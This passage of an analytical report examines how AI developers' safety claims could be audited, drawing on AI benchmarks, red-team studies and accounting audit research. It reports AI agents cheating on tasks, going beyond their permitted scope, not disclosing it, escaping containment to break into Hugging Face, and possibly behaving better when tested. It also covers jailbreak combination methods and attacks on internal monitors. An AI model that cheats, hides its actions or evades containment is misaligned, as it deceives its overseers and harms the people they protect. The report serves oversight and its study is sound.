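| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar figures means little. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise.

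OpenAI had disclosed more rogue agents than any other developer discussed here, yet its model cheated least by Gray Swan's score. Disclosure bias could explain much of the contrast, because the number of disclosed cases depends on what OpenAI chooses to publish, while Gray Swan's score does not. OpenAI may also have improved. Its plan after the break-in included more training against this kind of behaviour, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out four months later.

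An earlier outside test gives some support to the idea of improvement. AISI measured cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, and the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported the results in July. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The other two OpenAI models did so in 12.6% and 11.4% of runs, and the two Anthropic models in 9.1% and 7.8%. All three OpenAI models did worse than both Anthropic models, whereas OpenAI models had the four lowest scores in Gray Swan's results. But the two tests used different models and tasks, so the reversal could also come from the choice of test.

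AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules forbade. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI used an automated monitor to check the full record of each run, and tested the monitor against examples people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The models did not always disclose what they had done, so asking them would not have been enough.

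Cheating on tests may be a minor failure worth counting, because serious failures can arise in the same way. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat. A high score on Gray Swan's benchmark might therefore predict similar incidents, though no one yet knows how strongly.

Gray Swan also tests misuse safeguards by measuring how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Even at the lowest rate, 1.4%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

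Developers' silence about failures affects these test results less than it affects any incident count. However, the tests measure finished models under test conditions, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. They also provide little information about the organisation behind the model. They would have missed all four cases in the earlier table, because those failures involved research models, contractors' platforms and missing documents. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

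### Do safety ratings predict outcomes?

Several organisations grade developers on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an index of such grades, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written policies of twelve developers. If these grades are informative, developers with high grades should do better on tests that someone else designs and runs. A researcher could now check this by comparing the grades with Gray Swan's results.

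With twelve developers, a correlation between grades and test results would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A real but moderate link could easily go unnoticed, and a few developers with unusual scores could create a false one.

A developer's outcomes are also hard to sum up in a single score. Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests, a wider spread than the gap between most companies. Companies' rankings also change with the type of danger. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company-wide rating can't predict both results unless it is tied to specific models and dangers.

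Disclosed incidents would be an even worse test of the ratings. An index that rewards openness will tend to give higher grades to developers that publish their failures. Those developers will also have longer lists of disclosed incidents, so a researcher who took the lists at face value would conclude that good safety practices cause incidents.

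## Whether an outside examiner adds information

Gray Swan can test a released model without asking its developer, but it cannot see whether contractors are using the same model with the classifiers off. Finding that out requires access inside the company, which an employee or an outside examiner could have. An outside examiner is worth having if readers learn something the company would not have told them. Accounting researchers can study this directly, because for almost twenty years some American companies have had to get an auditor's opinion on their controls while others have published only management's assertion.

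### Companies with and without an auditor's opinion

In 2011 the SEC's staff studied companies with publicly held shares worth $75 million to $250 million, candidates for an exemption from Section 404(b). According to the SEC's latest proposal (2026), the staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose control deficiencies that management had not disclosed before. The staff also found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, according to a summary by the Center for Audit Quality (2011).

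*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them had weak controls that they neither reported nor repaired. Leaving the weaknesses unrepaired lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. Investors also learned of the weaknesses late, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

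It would be wrong to add the two costs together, because much of the $935 million moved between investors. When a share price falls late, people who bought before the fall lose money to the people who sold to them. The $719 million is closer to a true loss, and it is almost twice the savings. But it depends on the researchers' estimate of which companies had unreported weaknesses, since nobody can look those up.

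The 2020 exemption for companies with revenue under $100 million allowed a cleaner test. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared companies under the threshold with companies just over it, before and after the change. If audits of controls had been preventing errors, the exempt companies' reporting should have worsened relative to the others'. The researchers found no evidence that it did, whether measured by reported material weaknesses, the frequency of misstatements or abnormal accruals.

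The count of material weaknesses is a poor measure here because an auditor's absence can affect both how many weaknesses exist and how many are disclosed. Suppose that 20 companies have weaknesses and that auditors reveal 15 of them. After an exemption, the number with weaknesses might rise to 25 while management, working alone, still reports 15, so the published count would not change. This offset can't explain why misstatements also did not rise, although some misstatements may take years to be discovered.

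*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative to SOX*, an earlier study of companies with a market value under $150 million, also supports the critics. When the smallest of these companies first had to publish management's assertion, their risk of material misstatement fell more than it did at slightly larger companies already subject to outside attestation. Writing the report themselves apparently helped the smallest companies. But the larger companies had gone through their first years of Section 404 earlier, so they may have had less left to improve.

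The GAO's figures on restatements are weaker evidence for outside attestation than they appear. Of the 56 exempt companies in its sample, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 (59%) that needed an auditor's opinion. The GAO warns against generalising from this sample. Even in a random sample of the same size, a gap this large would appear about one time in seven if there were no real difference. The figures could also mean that exempt companies had worse controls, or only that they were more willing to admit weaknesses.

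Companies often report ineffective controls even without an auditor's opinion. In the SEC's recent data, about 42% of companies in the smallest size class, which is exempt from the auditor requirement, did so in an average year, compared with 16% in the middle class and 5% in the largest. Size probably explains much of the difference, because a finance department of three people cannot easily divide its duties. About a quarter of the smallest companies had reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 0.4% of the largest, so disclosing a weakness evidently does not ensure that anyone repairs it.

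Where the law requires an opinion from both management and an auditor, the two almost always agree. But each side hears what the other has found before either publishes, so readers can't tell from the final reports what management would have written alone, or whether the auditor added anything.

The evidence that auditors reveal hidden weaknesses is fairly good, though much of it is old. Guragai and Hutchison's finding that a disclosed weakness means more when an auditor took part also supports this. Little evidence supports Westland's claim that outside reports are three times as informative. The evidence that auditors' opinions also reduce errors is weaker, and the best recent study found no such effect among companies with low revenue.

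### The SEC's proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring an outside auditor's opinion on controls only from companies that have been reporting for five years and whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion. The change would exempt 1,596 companies, about three in five of those that now need such an opinion. The SEC stresses that the companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares.

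The SEC expects that many companies' assessments of their controls would become less reliable without attestation, and it cites research linking ineffective controls to more restatements and more fraud. It weighs this against the cost to smaller companies and the study of the 2020 exemption. It also argues that the newly exempt companies would be larger than those exempt today, and that analysts and journalists watch them more closely, so auditors would have had fewer weaknesses to find.

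That last argument is reasonable, but it weakens the SEC's use of the 2020 study. If larger companies differ so much from smaller ones, a result from companies with less than $100 million in revenue may not hold for a company worth $1.5 billion.

If each of the 1,596 companies saved $219,000 a year, the GAO's median increase in audit fees, they would together save about $350 million a year, and probably more, because fees rise with company size. The SEC's estimate of $1.9 billion a year covers the whole proposal, which would also let companies disclose less about executive pay and other matters.

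Exempt companies can still buy an audit of their controls, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. The SEC infers that most of them think an audit costs more than it is worth to them, but concedes that they may ignore benefits to outsiders. Cunningham (2025) described one such benefit to Congress, although he supports wider exemptions. He said that passive investors, who hold shares in the whole market, rely on the system as a guardrail, while each company and its active investors pay for their part of it. A company could therefore reasonably decline an audit that would be worth its price to the market as a whole.

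Georgiev (2026) objects that many of the newly exempt companies are not small. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and publicly held shares worth $144 billion, would qualify because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. Reddit would also qualify, and both companies already obtain an auditor's opinion on their controls. He also rejects the 93.5% figure as a defence, arguing that the law protects investors in each company, not owners of the market as a whole.

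The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public, but Georgiev calls the evidence for this "mixed at best". His position is the stronger one, because the SEC itself cites studies that attribute the decline in listings to other causes, such as mergers and the growth of private capital. Its staff also found in 2011 that an exemption would not by itself bring in more listings. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026, when opponents were still urging the agency to withdraw it.

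An exempt company still has an auditor for its accounts. That auditor must learn how the controls work and tell management and the audit committee in writing about any serious weakness it finds. McCallen and colleagues therefore measured the effect of an auditor doing less. An AI developer without an outside examiner usually has nobody in a similar role, so their result is weak evidence that developers could do without an examiner.

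### Who chooses and pays the examiner

American companies choose and pay their own auditors, and audit offices that issue more adverse opinions on controls grow more slowly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India that tested what happens when examiners no longer depend on the companies they examine.

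Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure the plant's pollution. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years running, and a firm that files false reports can lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while properly auditing a typical textile factory would cost the audit firm around 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some readings.

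The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the arrangement for that half in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
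- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false readings sat just below the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

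The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so their operators had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. In their view, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if no one rechecked the work, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own auditors. Non-randomized evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

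Gujarat's old audit system was so poor that it left more room for improvement than American accounting does. The United States also already has a partial equivalent of Gujarat's rechecks. The PCAOB inspects audits, and DeFond and Lennox linked its inspections to auditors issuing more adverse opinions when they were deserved.

The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. A second team can also send an AI classifier the same forbidden requests the first team sent. However, it can verify whether the classifier was running last March only if the developer kept a log that its staff could not have altered.

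### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an examination of an AI developer could have found. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Examination | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months on one system, with several versions of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
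| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more, with partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff interviews | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years of continuous oversight, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
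| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. According to the paper, the two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026 and might take until 2027 even with heavy investment.

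An accurate examination of one product can give a misleading picture of the company, which the paper calls an abstraction error. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows how this could happen. An AAL-1 examiner who tested the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers running and could truthfully have written a favourable report. An AAL-2 examiner would have found the gap only if the contractors' platforms were among the systems they chose to examine. At AAL-3 every system is in scope, so an examiner would probably have noticed the gap.

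An examiner who tested only a released model would also have learned nothing about OpenAI's containment failures. But an AAL-2 examiner in June 2026 would have had a right to information about earlier incidents, which should have included the agents that staff had seen on the internet in May.

The paper also asks for more independence at higher levels. An AAL-1 examiner need only disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, examiners must not depend too heavily on one client, and people must wait before moving between jobs at an examiner and a developer. AAL-3 is the first level at which the money must come from someone other than the developer. The experiment in Gujarat is a reason to require outside funding at lower levels. A central fund needs only a bank account and an agreement on who pays into it, while access to every internal system may need technology that does not exist yet. The paper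 does say that alternatives to payment by the developer urgently need to be explored.

### Internal audit

A developer can also set up an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Most listed companies have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes what such a team could do at an AI developer.

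An outside examiner could check the model itself, the systems around it or the company's governance. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Findings about systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay accurate for longer. Findings about governance, such as who can approve a release or override a safeguard, stay accurate longest, and these checks cost least. In accounting, the weaknesses that predicted fraud were company-wide, so governance checks may also be among the most informative.

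The audit team could consist of employees, outside contractors or both. Employees are less of a security risk but may find it harder to criticise colleagues. The paper describes advantages of having a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and decides how much each may see.

It also recommends checking different things at different intervals. Major models come out about every 110 days, so an examiner who tested them once a year could miss three releases. A yearly check may be enough for the board's procedures, while software could check continuously that each classifier is on.

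Internal auditors who could read every team's incident records might have helped OpenAI connect its warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. But an internal auditor's findings go to the board, and the public learns of them only if the company chooses to publish them. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks properly, but that person doesn't have to come from outside the company.

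For readers outside the company, internal audit is therefore most useful when an outside examiner can build on it. The examiner could repeat a random sample of the internal team's checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and spend the remaining time on areas the team left out.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user and mainly tested what models could do. OpenAI describes such tests of GPT-5, in which outside teams used their own methods to test the model's capacity for deception, cyberattacks and long independent tasks. These tests help establish whether a model needs safeguards, but they don't show whether its safeguards are running.

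METR has since gone further in several projects. In one, described on its website, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Similarly, SEC staff found in 2011 that outsiders who test controls discover problems management had not reported. But the METR test is only one case, and Anthropic had allowed it.

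An examiner can also show readers how much evidence lies behind a claim. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the models had become too capable for most of the company's tests. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed after it considered the revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

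METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Two months after the assessment period, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. METR had been worried about the right kind of failure, but it judged only what was plausible across four companies, so this does not prove it could have predicted the failure at OpenAI.

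In autumn 2026, two AI developers announced more lasting roles for outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

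These arrangements give examiners much better access than Gujarat's auditors had. Those auditors visited each plant three times a year on dates the plant knew beforehand, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. An examiner who works inside a developer for months can see what happens on ordinary days and may hear about problems that nobody wrote down.

At AI developers, the examiners' independence is less secure than it was in the experiment, where plants could not choose their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed terms with examiners they had accepted. The comparison with bank examiners overstates these examiners' independence, because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't dismiss them. An evaluator who fears that a harsh report will end the arrangement has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat who hoped to be rehired the next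 year.

Removing the fee would not fully solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An organisation that takes no money from a developer may still need access, so a central fund would have to come with a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after an unfavourable finding.

Long contact may also make examiners sympathetic to their hosts. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent three days a year at a plant, so we can infer little from their behaviour about an examiner who sees the safety team every day.

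The right to publish partly makes up for these problems. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plant. METR can't fine Anthropic, but it can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't stop it. Redactions do less damage when the examiner is allowed to say that the company made them, as METR was in its review of Anthropic's August report. OpenAI's ability to ask for delays could matter more, since a finding about a safeguard may be out of date within weeks. Readers could judge this better if each report gave the date the examiner finished it.

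Nobody is yet responsible for checking the examiners' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards for examiners and could withdraw their accreditation. In the meantime, OpenAI could ask two of its four examiners to assess the same safeguard separately. If only one found a flaw, or both missed one that came to light later, readers would learn something about the examiners as well as the safeguard.

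### Scarce examiners, leaks and box-ticking

Few people can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, and AI developers compete to hire them. The shortage is already visible, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR overlooked a type of danger, it might do so at both companies, and readers could mistake its two favourable reports for independent evidence.

The shortage is most serious for tests of the models themselves. The paper on internal audit points out that ordinary security and IT auditors already know how to check access controls, logs and incident records. Finding the gap in Anthropic's classifiers required a complete list of the places where people could use the model and someone to check the settings on each, but no knowledge of biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead examiner could hire different organisations for different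 parts of the job, which would free the scarce specialists for work only they can do.

Developers also worry about leaks, because a spy could bribe any outsider who has access to a company's systems, or a hacker could steal that person's account. The worry is legitimate, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. But examiners rarely need to take anything away. The company can let them read sensitive files in a secure room, limit how long their access lasts and show the most dangerous material to only one or two members of the team. Examiners can also answer many questions without seeing any secrets. To confirm that a classifier was running, for example, they need its settings and logs but not the model's weights.

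A developer that can redact whatever it calls confidential could remove embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. One remedy, suggested in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is to give the full report to the board and, in some cases, a regulator, and to publish a shorter version. Someone with the power to act would then have read the passages withheld from the public.

Experience with Section 404 most supports the third objection, that examinations turn into box-ticking. Cunningham complained that companies design controls to suit the audit, and a developer could do the same by producing tidy minutes of safety meetings at which nobody disagreed. An AAL-1 examination is especially vulnerable to this because it relies heavily on the company's own documents and statements.

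*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that examiners choose their own tests and keep the criteria safe from gaming. The evidence from Gujarat suggests going further and scoring examiners against repeat measurements. Almost a third of the old audits there contained false reports of compliance, despite a standard form, qualified staff and penalties for cheating. The audits improved when someone else began to repeat the readings and the auditor's income no longer depended on the plant being audited. A second team can easily repeat a test of a classifier by sending it the same requests, but repeating a governance review is harder because two honest examiners may disagree about whether anyone was really reading the alerts.

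## How to write a safeguard claim that can be tested

A second team can check a safeguard claim only if the developer has stated what it tested and what result would count against the claim. Published claims often leave this out. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), xAI writes that before releasing a model, it checks that the model's capabilities are "adequately safeguarded against misuse". The same post describes an outside test in which its model Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of tasks that hid a biological hazard in what looked like ordinary research. xAI reports that no other model in the test refused such tasks more reliably. Grok's safeguards may therefore be adequate compared with those of its competitors, but a reader can't tell whether xAI also considers them adequate to stop someone who wants to make a weapon.

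Wording this vague fits almost any level of protection. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous biological queries and the most cautious almost 100%. Written policies can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer only 10% of the marks for measurable safeguard targets, because its policy said only that protection "might entail achieving a high overall recall rate". (Recall is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard catches.)

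A figure is useful only if readers know what it measures. In a post on 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post left out how many requests OpenAI tried, who wrote them, and how many of the other 8.5% its separate classifiers would have stopped. OpenAI promised more detail in the model's system card.

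### The parts of a testable claim

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what requirement their safeguards must meet and which attackers the safeguards must stop, then list the safeguards, present the evidence, plan regular reassessments, and argue that all this is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because one model can have different safeguards on different platforms. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) adds that readers should be able to see which decision depends on the claim, such as whether to release the model.

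The table below combines these proposals with accounting's practice of specifying dates and periods. It rewrites xAI's phrase as a claim about an imaginary Model X. All the figures are invented, and no developer is known to use this exact format.

| Part | Illustrative claim |
|---|---|
| System and version | Model X 2.1 with classifier version 7, on the public app and the programming interface. The claim excludes contractors' platforms. |
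| Harm and attacker | Detailed help with producing a dangerous pathogen. The attacker has a biology degree, an ordinary paid account, $10,000 and one month. |
| Testing effort | 300 attempts, drawn at random from a private set of 20,000. Ten expert teams also worked separately for 40 hours each. |
| What counts as failure | At least two of three biologists judge that an answer would save the attacker substantial work. An answer they cannot judge counts as a failure. |
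| Result and uncertainty | None of the 300 attempts succeeded, so the failure rate on the private set is below 1% (95% confidence). One of the ten teams succeeded, so the true success rate for such teams could be as high as 39%. |
| Known weaknesses | The successful team spread its request over a very long conversation. The developer plans a repair by 31 October. |
| Period covered | 1 June to 31 August 2026. Automatic logs show that the classifier ran throughout, except for 42 minutes on 9 July. |
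| Withdrawal | The claim lapses on 28 February 2027. It lapses earlier if the developer changes the model or the classifier, or if anyone finds a method that works on most of the private set. |

This claim is less comforting than "adequately safeguarded", but a reader can check it more easily. Anyone who reads the first row will immediately ask what protects the contractors' platforms. If Anthropic had reported platform by platform, as GovAI recommends, it would have had to write down whether its biological classifiers were running for contractors.

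The meaning of a test result depends on how the claim describes the attacker. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a concrete security claim has to specify the attacker's time or number of queries, the attacker's access, and what counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly treats the results of red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) as estimates that are meaningful only for a stated kind of threat. A classifier that stops curious teenagers 99% of the time has the same score as one that stops professional biologists 99% of the time, but it offers much less protection.

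Small choices about what counts as failure can also change the result. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the AI model used as a grader refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 answers. Many of those 240 were successful attacks. Counting the ungraded answers as safe would have understated the attackers' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for the affected safeguards.

The unit being counted also matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an Anthropic result in which four of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to give a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts produced a harmful one. Outsiders therefore could not work out what share of the responses was harmful, even though responses are what users receive. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both an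 exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

The last row of the table gives the claim an expiry date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a hypothetical developer reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and whenever something material changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed that examiners' findings expire automatically. This is stricter because an old claim lapses without anyone having to act, rather than staying on the developer's website after a missed reassessment.

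### What 300 clean attempts show

To see where the example's 1% comes from, suppose the classifier misses 1% of the attempts in the private set. It then has a 0.99 chance of blocking one random attempt, and a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of blocking 300 in a row. A higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 random attempts can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence.

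For *n* attempts without a failure, the general formula is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Kaur gives 299 as the exact number of clean attempts needed for a 1% limit. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000, so this method takes far more testing when failures are rare. The test still gives a limit if a few attempts succeed. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

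The tester must set the number of attempts in advance and report every batch. If a developer's classifier misses 1% of attempts, a single batch of 300 has a 5% chance of showing no misses. If the developer runs ten such batches and publishes only the best, that chance rises to about 40%.

The attempts must also be independent. If a tester writes 12 prompts and makes 25 versions of each, the classifier will probably give similar results for versions of the same prompt. If those results have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 3.4%.

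Even a random sample supports claims only about the set it was drawn from. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is reason to think the test prompts resemble real queries. When Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with real users' queries, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Attackers' queries might be closer to the test prompts than ordinary users' queries are, but there is no large public collection of real attacks with which to check this.

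### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The rule of three fails against an attacker who learns from each attempt. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each wheel clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief who listens needs at most 40 tries to open it. A tester who makes 300 random guesses will probably fail and might call the lock secure. An attacker can use a model's refusals as the thief uses the clicks, by changing one part of a request at a time and noting which changes get further.

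Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign by one expert as a single trial, however many messages the expert sends. If one expert sends 300 messages and fails, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on how often such experts would succeed, which is hardly a limit. If ten separate experts all fail, the limit falls to 26%. Reaching 1% would take about 300 separate campaigns, which few developers could afford.

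Skilled attackers succeed more often, even before they learn from their attempts. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations met that threshold, compared with 385 of 500 expert-built ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations and 231 of 500 expert-built ones met it. The experts had not tailored their combinations to any one model, and the study left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, so a persistent attacker might do better.

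Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues calculated the minimum an attacker using their random search would probably have to spend to find one, rather than calling the models secure. This is a good way to report that no jailbreak was found, because readers learn how much effort the safeguard has withstood and which attack method was used.

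An expert's failure to break a safeguard can still be strong evidence that it works if that expert usually breaks weak ones. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a system that the tester knows to be unsafe, which for a classifier could be a deliberately weakened copy. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of sound ones. If it fails to break a new classifier, the odds that the classifier is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If a second team breaks 90% of weak classifiers but also 85% of sound ones, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. By Kaur's calculation, one campaign by the first team can be worth up to 4,400 random prompts when the classifier failure being tested for is rare. Developers should therefore publish how often their testers break a system known to be weak, which few currently do.

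### Graded findings

An auditor's published opinion on financial controls has two main outcomes, clean or adverse. Christensen, Neuman and Rice (2019), in *The Loss of Information Associated with Binary Audit Reports*, found that companies whose reports had improved from adverse to clean were still more likely to restate their accounts for the clean year than companies with no material weakness in either year. The auditors seem to have known about the remaining risk, since they charged these clients more and took longer over their reports, but investors saw only that the controls were rated "effective".

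The same study found this pattern in auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. After an auditor withdrew such a warning, the company was still more likely to go bankrupt than one that had never received a warning. Matched comparisons gave the same results. The study shows that auditors had useful information that a two-valued report could not convey, though it doesn't prove that a three-grade report would predict better.

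AI developers could publish more than two grades from the start. GovAI has outlined composite "safeguard levels", and OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Accounting's three grades of deficiency would cover more kinds of problem, including classifiers that were never switched on. The adaptation of those grades below is a suggestion, not a published standard.

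| Grade | Meaning for an AI safeguard | Example | Who should hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a safeguard does not let it stop or catch a stated failure in time, but other safeguards make serious harm unlikely | A classifier goes down for ten minutes while a second filter keeps running | Managers |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the board | A classifier stays off for a week for 50 vetted users, and staff review all their conversations daily | The board, then the public in the next report |
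| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the safeguards together would fail to prevent a severe harm named in the claim, or to catch it in time | A known jailbreak works on most dangerous requests, and no other safeguard would catch it | The board and the regulator at once, and the public after a repair or a fixed delay |

As in accounting, a defect's grade would depend on what could happen because of it. Two more of the PCAOB's rules would work well here. Another control can lower the grade only if that control is precise enough to catch a serious failure, and several small defects that affect the same thing can add up to a material weakness.

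By these rules, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers would probably have been at least a significant deficiency. Calling it a material weakness would require knowing who the contractors were, what they could have learned from the models, and whether anyone was monitoring their conversations at the time. The search staff made months later would not count as monitoring, because it could not have caught a weapons request in time.

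The phrase "reasonable possibility" would need adjusting. It works for accounting errors, where the worst result is a large financial loss. In ordinary speech, a 1% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic might not count as a reasonable possibility, but no board should treat it as minor. The earlier accounting threshold, "more than a remote likelihood", would suit catastrophic harms better.

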